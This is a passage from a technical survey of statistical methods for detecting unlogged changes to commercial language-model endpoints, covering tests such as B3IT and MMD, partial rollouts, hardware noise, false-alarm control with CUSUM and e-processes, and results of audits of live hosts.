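Chauvin and colleagues extended TinyChange to include both larger and smaller changes for their study of B3IT. They used nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, up to 4,096 steps of fine-tuning, and pruning that removed as little as one weight in a million. The average scores from this study therefore can't be compared with those from the log probability study, even for the same test.

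Every method received 50 reference answers per prompt. The competing tests were tried with many settings, including temperature zero. The best black-box competitor was the MMD test at temperature zero.

| Test | Cost per year | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| B3IT | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| MMD at temperature zero | $2.20 | 0.61 |
| MMD at temperature zero | $67 | 0.88 |

No other black-box test reached 0.9 at any price tested. B3IT came close to log probability tracking and scored 0.87 on copies with a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

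B3IT's published cost of $2.20 covers all 15 of its requests every hour. The published cost of log probability tracking is $0.14, but counted the same way it is about $1.40, which is much closer to B3IT's.

The MMD test did best at temperature zero. Gao and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 to see more than the likeliest tokens, but random sampling at that temperature also hides small changes. Temperature zero removes most of that randomness. An answer several tokens long also has several chances to reach a point where two tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change can then switch which token is chosen and alter every token after it.

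B3IT can cost even less on live endpoints. At the average prices of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, hourly testing would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year, plus less than a cent for setup. Most of these endpoints served cheap models that answered without reasoning first. Some endpoints for the reasoning model Qwen3-32B returned text only when the researchers allowed 256 tokens of reasoning. If a model used all 256 on each request, hourly testing at the prices behind the $2.20 figure would cost about $400 a year.

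Chauvin and colleagues altered nine models for these comparisons. None had more than 9 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are far bigger. One of the nine, OLMo 2 7B, began its answer to every prompt with the same token, so the researchers had to use the second token instead. Testers can easily do the same for similar models, but they have to notice the problem first.

### Two very different results for quantization

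Gao and colleagues reported a median power of 77.4% for the MMD test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reported that the test's power to detect quantization in smaller models was below 20% and usually near 5%, the rate expected from false alarms alone. Both teams used 25 Wikipedia passages in several languages, with the same answer length, temperature and false-alarm rate.

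Most of the disagreement comes from what each figure covers. The median of 77.4% combines watermarks with 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions of five models, two of which have 70 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues' low figure is for quantization of smaller models, and their experiments with this test used 8-bit copies. Gao and colleagues also had trouble with those:

| Model | Power against 8-bit quantization |
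|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% |
| OLMo 7B | 36% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% |
| Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B | 100% |

The median for the six smaller models is 27%, which is still higher than Cai and colleagues found. The choice of passages could easily explain the remaining difference, since it had a large effect on Gao and colleagues' results. Cai and colleagues also computed their p-values by shuffling instead of simulation, but that probably matters little.

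A tester who collects 250 answers from a small model and finds no change has therefore learned very little about whether the model was quantized to 8 bits. Collecting more answers helps and costs little. On the most expensive endpoint that Gao and colleagues tested, an audit with Wikipedia passages cost $0.14, and audits with longer answers cost less than $1. On the cheapest endpoint, three audits together cost less than $0.02.

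Cai and colleagues also tried to detect quantization by training classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models. The classifiers identified the right version 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance, although the same kind of classifier can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. These classifiers look at one answer at a time, and a shift that can't be detected in a single answer may still be detectable across hundreds.

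Overall benchmark scores were hardly more useful. On the full MMLU benchmark, Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% at its original precision and 77.8% in FP8, an 8-bit format. Gemma-2 9B scored 71.9% at both precisions. The algebra test in TinyChange did better partly because it compares accuracy question by question. If a change makes the model fail a question it used to pass and pass one it used to fail, the total score stays the same, but the test counts both differences.

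### When a change reaches only some requests

So far, every answer has come from the altered model. In practice, providers often apply a change to a small share of traffic first. Suppose a provider sends a share s of its requests to a new configuration, with output distribution Q, and the rest to the old configuration, with output distribution P. The tester then receives answers from a mixture of the two distributions, M.

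Let A be the average similarity of two outputs from P, B that of two outputs from Q, and C that of one output from each. Two outputs from the mixture both come from P with probability (1 − s)², both from Q with probability s², and otherwise one from each. The three averages in the MMD are therefore

- **within the reference:** A
- **within the mixture:** (1 − s)²A + s²B + 2s(1 − s)C
- **between the two:** (1 − s)A + sC

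Adding the first two and subtracting twice the third gives

MMD(P, M) = s²(A + B − 2C) = s² × MMD(P, Q)

If the change reaches 10% of requests, the MMD (which is a squared distance here, as before) falls to 1% of its full value.

When nothing has changed, the random variation in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of outputs from each source. N must therefore grow roughly in proportion to 1/s² to keep the signal equally clear.

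| Share of requests affected | MMD compared with a full change | Outputs needed if 250 reveal a full change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1,000 |
| 16% | 2.6% | 9,800 |
| 10% | 1% | 25,000 |
| 0.8% | 0.006% | 3.9 million |

The tester also needs a larger reference sample and must collect it before the change. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging only the reference sample, from 250 outputs to as many as 10,000, raised the test's power slightly.

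Two experiments fit this rule. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 8-bit and original versions of large Llama models. When 20% came from the 8-bit version, the test's power fell to about 5%. Under the formula, the MMD is then 4% of its full value, so the tester would need about 25 times as many answers.

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) mixed texts from two older OpenAI models in proportions that differed by a few percentage points. It compared the number of words per text in each mixture using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 11,000 texts per mixture, the test distinguished 97% of pairs that differed by 3 points and none that differed by 2. With 22,000 texts, it distinguished 84% of pairs that differed by 2 points and none that differed by 1. Doubling the number of texts should reduce the smallest detectable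 difference by a factor of √2, from 3 points to about 2.1, which roughly matches these results.

The tester needs far fewer requests if the new configuration gives answers that the old one never gave, because one such answer is enough to detect the change. The probability of getting at least one in n requests is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires 29 requests when s is 10% and 373 when it is 0.8%. Log probabilities might also reveal a change from a single response, if its values were far outside the usual range. But the standard version of log probability tracking averages the responses first, which makes one unusual response harder to detect.

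### Anthropic's routing fault in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic's systems began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version with a longer context window. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary of the company's account, says that the fault started on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic balanced traffic sent more requests to those servers.

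InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reports from Anthropic's account that the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. If 250 answers would reveal a change that affects every request, the tester would have needed about 9,800 answers within that hour to detect the fault. At the highest price in Gao and colleagues' audits, one test of that size costs about $5.50, and repeating it every hour costs about $48,000 a year. During the first weeks, when the fault affected 0.8% of requests, the tester would have needed millions of answers.

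Two other faults overlapped with this one, one that corrupted the output on some of Anthropic's servers and one caused by a compiler error. Corrupted text might have been easier to find, because a service working normally would rarely produce it, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the faults went undetected for weeks.

The 1/s² rule assumes that each request has the same independent chance of reaching the new configuration. In Anthropic's case, Kellogg (2025) reports in *Anthropic full postmortem* that the routing was "sticky", meaning that a session that reached the wrong servers kept going back to them. A tester who sent every request in one session could therefore have seen the fault constantly or not at all.

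Providers can also assign a new configuration by account. A tester with one account then sees either the whole change or none of it, and can improve the chance of seeing it by using more accounts but not by sending more requests. If 10% of accounts are randomly assigned the new configuration, a tester with 20 accounts has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of having at least one with it.

The tester has to test each account separately, because pooling the answers would dilute the change again. At 250 answers per account, testing 20 accounts takes 5,000 answers instead of 25,000. The tester also needs a stricter threshold, since 20 tests give 20 chances of a false alarm. Small rollouts remain hard to find, because if only 0.8% of accounts are affected, a sample of 20 has a 15% chance of including an affected account.

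### Which kinds of change have researchers measured?

A configuration log covers much more than weights, but researchers have mostly tested changes that are easy to make to an open-weight model.

| Kind of change | What researchers have measured | What they have left out |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | MMD detects 8-bit copies 6% to 100% of the time, depending on the model | Log probability tracking and B3IT in controlled tests |
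| Fine-tuning | Log probability tracking and B3IT detect most single steps | LoRA at its usual learning rates |
| System prompt | Several tests detect added instructions | Log probability tracking and B3IT in controlled tests |
| Output filter | Nothing | The power of any test |
| Answer length | Word counts can distinguish models | A new length limit on one model |
| Tools | Which of the tester's tools a model picks | Changes to the provider's own tools |
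| Behaviour on rare topics | A few hidden beliefs added through system prompts | Changes that affect only rare prompts |

The best evidence is for detecting fine-tuning, though the amount of training differs between studies. Gao and colleagues' MMD test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 steps, by which point the model had trained on 1,000 examples. In TinyChange, each step uses a single example.

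Dima and colleagues tested changes to a system prompt by having Llama 3 70B write 3,000 fictional book reviews with each of three versions. The first was a plain prompt. The second added "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever" and an instruction to ignore that statement. The third did the same but replaced darkest and saddest with brightest and happiest. They scored how positive each review was and compared the distributions. Both additions produced p-values below 10⁻²⁴ against the plain prompt, so a few hundred reviews would probably have been enough to detect either change. Both additions, even the happy one, made the reviews less positive, so a test like this can show that the prompt changed but is a poor guide to the content of the new text.

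An output filter is harder to test for, because it does nothing until a request triggers it. Once triggered, it may be obvious, since a refusal looks very different from an ordinary answer. The tester's main problem is guessing which topics the filter covers. Testing each prompt separately also helps, because in a combined MMD test, a filter that affects one of 25 prompts contributes only a twenty-fifth of the distance it causes on that prompt.

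A few words in a system prompt can change the length of answers. InfoQ (2026) describes an edit that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. The edit added the instruction "keep final responses to 100 words or less". Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic reversed the edit on 20 April.

An outsider with access to the affected product could probably have detected that edit by counting words, if answers had often been longer before. Word count was also the most sensitive single measure in Dima and colleagues' experiments with mixtures. But an MMD test that stops every answer at 50 tokens can't detect a 100-word limit directly. It could detect only any effect the instruction has on the opening words, and the same is true of tests that use the first token.

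The evidence on tools comes from AgentProv, which records how a model chooses among tools that the tester supplies. A provider can also give the model the provider's own tools, such as web search, and later remove them. A tester could check for search by asking about yesterday's news, but none of these studies measured how reliable that check is.

Changes that affect only rare topics are the easiest to miss. If a change alters the answers to one ordinary prompt in 1,000, a random set of 25 prompts has a 2.5% chance of including an affected one, however many times the tester sends each prompt. Such a change is easier to detect if it involves retraining, because training on one subject usually shifts answers on others. For example, if an attacker used fine-tuning to install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, log probability tracking might detect the altered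 weights without the phrase. Chauvin and colleagues give backdoors as one reason to monitor AI services, but TinyChange doesn't include any.

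## How often does continuous testing raise a false alarm?

Someone who checks whether a log is complete has to keep testing, because an unlogged change could come at any time. Even a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is low for a single test, produces about 88 false alarms per endpoint in a year of hourly tests.

Some unwanted alarms come from real changes that many logs wouldn't have to record. For example, a provider may move a model to different chips or update a low-level routine, which may shift the outputs slightly. Better statistics can reduce the alarms caused by chance, but not the ones caused by these changes.

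### A year of tests

If the service doesn't change, the expected number of false alarms is the number of tests multiplied by the false-alarm rate per test. Testing once an hour means 8,760 tests a year.

| False-alarm rate per test | Hourly tests, per year | Daily tests, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 438 | 18 |
| 1% | 88 | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 0.04 |

To get one false alarm a year from hourly tests, the tester needs a false-alarm rate of 1/8,760 per test, or about 0.0001. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles can't reach that rate, because its smallest possible p-value under Phipson and Smyth's formula is 1/1,001. A tester who instead uses the share of shuffles with a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and raises an alarm only when that share is zero, will still get about nine false alarms a year. The test needs at least 8,759 shuffles, which take more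 computing time but no extra requests to the endpoint.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often endpoints change. Suppose each endpoint has 0.86 real changes a year, the rate that Chauvin and colleagues estimated by monitoring live services. Daily tests with a 1% false-alarm rate add 3.65 false alarms a year. Even if the tests catch every real change, only 0.86 of 4.51 alarms, or 19%, are real. If they catch half of the changes, the share falls to 11%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while still catching every change raises the share to 70%.

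Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect of repeated testing in a different setting. Companies often use one language model, called a judge, to score another's answers. Li checked whether the judge itself had changed by regularly having it re-score a fixed set of texts that people had already rated. One method was a z-test, which compares an average with its expected value. Li ran it at the 5% level on a rolling window of recent scores after every new score, without correcting for the repeated testing.

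The z-test raised an alarm on 75% of unchanged streams of assistant answers and 67% of unchanged streams of summaries. When the judge did change, the test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs with assistant answers and 10 of 60 with summaries. These rates come from an evaluation pipeline and may not match those for an AI service's endpoint. They also depend on the length of the stream. Each stream had about 240 re-scored texts, and if the tests had been independent, nearly every stream would have had a false alarm. Successive windows share most of their data, so the false alarms came in clusters and some streams had none.

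### Alarms caused by hardware and load

Computers round their results at each step, so the order of the steps can affect a sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that up to 101.

A language model's scores come from a huge number of such sums, and the order of addition can depend on the batch of requests being processed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, points out that serving software may split up a calculation differently when the batch size changes. The result can be repeatable for a given batch, but customers can't control which batch their request joins. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which says nearly all endpoints give inconsistent results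 mainly because load varies, and batch size varies with it.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary for this reason. They ran four open-weight models on four types of chip and repeated each prompt 50 times alongside other requests. About 90% of the probabilities varied by at most 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and much larger for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

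The formula for token probabilities explains this pattern. With two tokens in the running, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the probability p by about

p(1 − p) × δ

If the gap moves by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, while a probability of 99% rises only to 99.1%. Hardware noise therefore has the most effect on border inputs, where the near-tie makes B3IT as sensitive to a small change in rounding as to a small change in the weights. Chauvin and colleagues say that calibrating tests against hardware noise becomes critical as the tests become more sensitive.

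A tester can't easily predict the size of the noise. Fu and colleagues found that it grew as they increased the batch size from 2 to 16 on a single chip. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the opposite for batches of 8 to 32 spread over two or four chips. Larger batches gave steadier probabilities, while using more chips generally made them less steady. The two experiments differed in several ways, so a tester has to measure the noise on each endpoint.

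Constant noise doesn't cause extra false alarms, because it affects the reference sample and the new sample equally, and the permutation test allows for it. False alarms become more likely when the noise differs between the two samples. If a tester collects the whole reference sample in ten minutes at night, it may reflect one set of chips under light load, and the same endpoint could look different at noon. Spreading the reference requests over several days would make such false alarms much less likely.

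A lasting change of hardware is harder to allow for. In a controlled comparison, Cai and colleagues found that the same model's log probabilities differed between two Nvidia chips, the H100 and A100, and between two serving programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. They also sent 100 prompts to several commercial services at temperature zero, and no service's outputs exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies of the models.

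They also note that the MMD between two instances of one model can be quite large even when a reputable host such as Together AI serves one of them, and conclude that the test's results can't be fully trusted. The controlled comparison is stronger evidence, because nobody outside a commercial host can rule out that the host also changed the precision or the prompt template.

Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail's team told them the cause was a switch to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The alarm was statistically correct, but it was useful only if the log's rules require an entry for a new hardware provider.

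Hardware differences are more likely to change a long answer than a short one. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises an experiment that ran models with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. At temperature zero, the answers of reasoning models diverged within about 100 tokens on essentially every problem, and accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%. As a partial remedy, the paper describes routines whose results don't vary with batch size but still vary with the type of chip. The paper's own system, ReproFuse, is designed to give identical results on different types.

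Providers could therefore remove much of this noise, but doing so would slow their services. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, an open-source serving program. Few providers are likely to accept that slowdown for all their customers.

### Stricter thresholds and repeat tests

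The Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests, is the simplest way to reduce chance alarms. To keep the probability of any false alarm in a year of hourly tests below 5%, each test needs a threshold of 0.05/8,760, or about 0.000006.

Some tests can't produce a p-value that small. With ten responses from each period, log probability tracking can't produce a p-value below about 0.00001, so it would never raise an alarm under this correction. It would need at least eleven responses from each period and about 175,000 shuffles.

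For a simple comparison of two averages, a tester who lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.000006 needs only about 3.7 times as many answers to keep a power of 80%. A more basic problem is that the correction needs a fixed number of tests, which a monitor with no end date doesn't have.

A tester can often reduce false reports with little extra testing by collecting new answers after each alarm and reporting a change only if a repeat test agrees. If the two tests are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, both will raise an alarm by chance 0.01% of the time. Hourly testing would then produce about 0.9 false reports a year and require about 88 extra tests.

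A persistence rule extends this idea by requiring the difference to last. In daily monitoring with B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the average distance from the reference stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Even when nothing has changed, an endpoint with one evenly tied prompt returns three identical answers on 25% of days, but the chance of that on four given days in a row is 0.4%.

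The persistence rule delays every report by at least four days and can miss short-lived changes. Anthropic's 100-word limit on answers, which lasted four days, would have been a borderline case. The rule also doesn't prevent false alarms from a permanent switch to new hardware, because the difference in outputs persists.

Chauvin and colleagues instead used a very high threshold when they tracked log probabilities on live endpoints. Every hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They raised an alarm only if the average gap, S, was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean for that endpoint. Noisy endpoints therefore needed a larger change to set off an alarm.

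They chose this strict rule because they had no independent record of which changes were real, but it makes the method much less sensitive. An average gap of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical token on the list rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. In controlled tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but a change that small would probably not reach 1.0. The scores from TinyChange are therefore a poor guide to what this monitoring could detect.

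### Adding up small differences

A threshold treats a result just below it the same as one far below it, which wastes information. Several slightly high results in a row can be better evidence of a change than a single very high one. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) control chart makes use of this by keeping a running total:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

Here xₜ is the latest measurement, m is its normal average, and k is a tolerance. The total grows when measurements exceed m by more than k, and it never falls below zero. The tester raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, h.

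Suppose an endpoint's daily distance from its reference averages 0.20, and the tester sets k to 0.05 and h to 0.30.

| Day | Distance | Distance minus 0.25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.31 | +0.06 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.36 | +0.11 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.34 | +0.09 | 0.34 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 7, although no single distance was above 0.36. A test that required a single distance of at least 0.43 would not have raised one.

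When the normal average is unknown, the tester can use the related Page–Hinkley test, which replaces m with the average of all measurements so far. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a version that tests for both increases and decreases and can gradually give old evidence less weight.

A higher threshold h reduces false alarms but delays real ones. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for monitoring deployed language models with an alarm rule that limits false alarms and keeps the delay short. Testers usually describe a chart's false alarm rate by its average run length, the expected number of tests before the first false alarm. With hourly tests, one false alarm a year corresponds to an average run length of 8,760.

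To choose h, the tester needs to know how the measurements vary when nothing changes. Testers usually learn this by running the chart on data from a period without changes. An outsider testing a closed model can't be certain that any period was free of changes.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

An e-process doesn't need this calibration if the tester knows what to expect from an unchanged endpoint. It is a running score, W, that starts at 1 and never falls below zero. If nothing has changed, the expected value of W is at most 1 whenever the tester stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far.

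*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes the score as the wealth of someone betting that the model has changed. If the model hasn't changed, the bets are fair or worse, so the bettor can't expect to gain.

Suppose a border input returns A or B equally often, and the tester bets half of the current score on A each time. An A multiplies the score by 1.5 and a B by 0.5, so the average multiplier is 1 if the endpoint hasn't changed. If a change makes the endpoint always return A, a score that starts at 1 reaches 25.6 after eight answers.

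The tester raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm. For 5%, that is 20. The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) also uses for its tests:

P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

If 100 testers each start with a score of 1 and stop if they reach 20, their expected total score is at most 100 as long as the service doesn't change. So on average, no more than five of them can reach 20. This limit holds whether they check their scores once a year or after every answer.

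The test can continue after an unexpected answer. If the endpoint returns A, A, B and then only As, the score drops to about 1.1 after the B and passes 20 at the eleventh answer. The tester may change the size of each bet, as long as the size depends only on earlier answers. To cover a change towards either token, the tester can put half of the initial score on A and half on B. Ten identical answers then set off the alarm.

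This flexibility reduces statistical power somewhat. A tester who decided in advance to collect exactly five answers could raise an alarm at the 5% level if all five were As, since the probability of that happening by chance is 1/32. The e-process needs eight As to raise an alarm. But the tester who planned for five answers has then used up the permitted risk of a false alarm, while a tester using the e-process can keep collecting answers.

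In Li's comparison, an e-process raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams, against a limit of 10%. It detected a real update of the judge to a newer version in 97% of streams of assistant answers and 83% of streams of summaries. A Page–Hinkley test with a calibrated threshold also kept false alarms below 10%, but it detected the update in only 8% of the answer streams and 40% of the summary streams. This is a single comparison by the researcher who proposed the e-process, and the Page–Hinkley test's results depend heavily on its tolerance setting. The comparison is good evidence against the uncorrected z-test but weaker evidence against control charts in general.

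Leshin and colleagues apply the idea to endpoints. They compare each new set of answers with a baseline, turn the resulting p-values into evidence of this kind, and raise an alarm once enough accumulates. In a controlled test, they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, and the system needed 18 rounds to detect the change. Larger changes, such as quantization to 8 bits, set off an alarm in the next round.

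A standard way to convert a p-value is

e = 1 / (2√p)

The formula e = 1/(2√p) converts a p-value of 0.01 to an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 to about 0.7. When nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so e averages 1. If two independent tests each give a p-value of 0.01, their e-values multiply to 25, which is above the 20 needed for an alarm at the 5% level.

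Multiplying the evidence from successive tests is safe only if earlier results don't affect what to expect from the next one. Leshin and colleagues compare every new sample with the same baseline, so an unlucky baseline lowers all the p-values together. Their paper cites general methods for combining the evidence but doesn't give a formula, so it is unclear how well the false-alarm guarantee holds for their system.

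### Watching for years

A plain e-process also takes longer to detect a change the longer it has been running. In the example with A and B, the score tends to shrink while the endpoint stays the same, because one A and one B together multiply it by 0.75. After 100 answers split evenly between the two, the score is about 0.0000006. If the endpoint then starts returning only As, the tester needs 43 of them to reach 20, compared with eight at the start of the test.

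Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use an e-detector, which solves this by starting a new bet at every step. One version adds up the scores of all the bets:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × eₜ

M starts at 0, and eₜ is the latest multiplier, such as 1.5 or 0.5. Another version, based on CUSUM, keeps the highest score instead of the sum. If the tester raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α.

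With one answer an hour and a threshold of 8,760, the tester will wait at least a year on average for a false alarm. If a change makes the endpoint always return A, M passes the threshold within 20 hours, no matter how long the endpoint was stable before. The false-alarm guarantee is weaker than that of an e-process because it limits how often false alarms occur, not the probability of ever having one. It is probably more useful, though, for a monitor that runs for years.

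The example assumes that A and B were exactly tied before the change, which a tester never knows. Zhou and colleagues estimate normal behaviour from a calibration sample. They prove that the guarantee holds in the limit as that sample grows, and 30 observations were enough to control false alarms in their experiments. The experiments used streams of text and images, including data from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, so 30 may not be enough for endpoints.

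### Fixed and rolling references

All these methods compare new answers with a reference. A fixed reference stays the same until the tester replaces it, while a rolling reference moves forward in time. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for detecting changes in data, also lists a growing reference, which keeps its starting point and adds new data. B3IT uses a fixed reference, and Chauvin and colleagues used a rolling one for log probability tracking on live services.

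A test with a rolling reference can miss a slow change because the reference comes to include it. Suppose a provider moves one more percentage point of its traffic to a new configuration each day for 100 days. As with partial rollouts, the MMD depends on the square of the difference between the new configuration's shares of traffic on the days compared, so the number of outputs needed depends strongly on which days the tester chooses.

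| Comparison | Difference in shares | Outputs needed if 250 reveal a full change |
|---|---|---|
| Today with yesterday | 1 point | 2.5 million |
| This week with last week | 7 points | 51,000 |
| Day 50 with a fixed reference from day 0 | 50 points | 1,000 |
| Day 100 with a fixed reference from day 0 | 100 points | 250 |

A tester who compares each day's outputs only with the previous day's would see nothing unusual, even though the provider had gradually replaced the whole configuration.

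A rolling comparison also stops showing a sudden change once both windows contain only new answers. With two adjacent 24-hour windows, the difference is largest one day after the change, when one window contains only old answers and the other only new ones, and it is gone after two days. This pattern helps to date the change, but a tester who checks the results weekly could miss it. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), large windows may miss rapid changes, and small ones may not capture gradual changes.

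Testing against a fixed reference eventually detects slow changes, but any chance error in the reference affects every later test. For example, a test might compare the averages of two equally large samples at the 5% significance level. If the reference average happens to be exactly right, only about 0.6% of later tests raise a false alarm, or 49 a year with hourly testing. If it is off by two standard errors, which is unusual but not rare, 22% raise one, or about 1,900 a year. The 5% rate is an average over all possible references, so a tester using a single reference can have a rate well above or below it. Repeat tests and persistence rules don't fully solve this, because they use the same reference.

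A larger reference mostly solves this problem. With 50 reference samples for every three new ones, as in B3IT, a reference that is off by two standard errors would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to only about 7%.

Using both a fixed and a rolling reference covers more cases. *Q-TRACE* (2026), on detecting attacks against quantum encryption equipment, uses a fixed reference as well as a rolling one because an attack that builds up over a longer period than the rolling reference covers can evade it. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation services, compares the current run with the past 7 days to find sudden drops in quality, and the past 7 days with the past 30 to find gradual ones. It warns of a sudden drop at 1.5 points and a gradual one at 1.0, presumably because averages over longer periods are less noisy. Its 30-day baseline also moves, so it could still miss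 a sufficiently slow decline.

A fixed reference needs replacing after a real change, or every later test will raise the same alarm. Leshin and colleagues replace it with the newest answers after each alarm. In their controlled tests, each change produced exactly one alarm. But in November 2025, nearly every new sample of Moonshot's model Kimi K2 from the host DeepInfra set off another alarm, while samples from Moonshot's own endpoint set off none. DeepInfra may have been moving requests between different hardware, in which case a reference from a single round would capture only one of several normal states.

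A tester who checks a log should also collect a new reference after each logged change. But if the provider makes another, unlogged change before the tester finishes collecting, that change becomes part of the new reference and later tests won't show it. Collecting quickly reduces this risk, but a tester whose reference comes from a single hour is more likely to mistake the effects of a busy afternoon for a new configuration.

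## What have tests of live services found?

Since 2024, researchers have run these tests on hundreds of live endpoints and flagged dozens of possible changes, but they have learned the cause of very few. Researchers can tell which alarms are correct when they alter a model themselves, but on a commercial service only the provider knows, and providers rarely disclose this.

### Llama hosts in summer 2024

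The market has changed since the first large audit, which Gao and colleagues ran in the summer of 2024. They tested 31 endpoints at nine hosts serving four of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 models. They compared each endpoint's outputs with those of Meta's published weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and an endpoint failed only if it differed from both.

The researchers tested every endpoint with 25 Wikipedia passages. They also gave the smaller 8B models programming tasks and general instructions, with answers of up to 250 tokens. They ran each test on ten sets of samples, and an endpoint failed if at least five sets raised an alarm. The threshold was 1%, but they divided it by three for the overall count because they tested some endpoints with three kinds of prompt.

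Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks AI and Replicate. Each audit cost less than $1. Among the 8B models, which were tested with all three kinds of prompt, the programming tasks and instructions together detected failures at six endpoints, while the Wikipedia passages detected them at three.

Some of the differences were large. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, mainly because they were less varied. When the prompt was the start of a passage about a book of interviews, all three published samples from Perplexity named the same publisher and year, while the samples from Meta's weights didn't agree. A host could produce this pattern without swapping the model if it ignored the requested temperature and used a lower one.

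No host confirmed or denied a result, so the audit had no ground truth for its failures. It had a little for its passes. Together AI disclosed that it used quantization, yet its endpoints passed every test. Either the quantization didn't affect these endpoints or the test missed it, which is quite possible given how rarely the two-reference rule caught quantized copies in simulations. (Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

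A one-time audit also can't show when a change was made. An endpoint that failed in August 2024 may have served the same altered model since its launch. If so, a log's first entry would be wrong, but no later entry would be missing.

### Hourly monitoring in 2025

To find changes over time, Chauvin and colleagues used log probability tracking on 189 endpoints at ten providers. They sampled hourly for more than four months in 2025, though not every endpoint was available throughout. The average endpoint contributed about 12 weeks, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years.

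With about 375,000 hourly comparisons, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced about 375 false alarms. The strict threshold (S above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average) guards against that.

On a steady endpoint, the threshold for S is usually the fixed minimum of 1.0. For example, if S averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, 12 standard deviations above average is only 0.29. On a noisy endpoint where S averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same calculation gives 1.5, so S has to reach 1.5.

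The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
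| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

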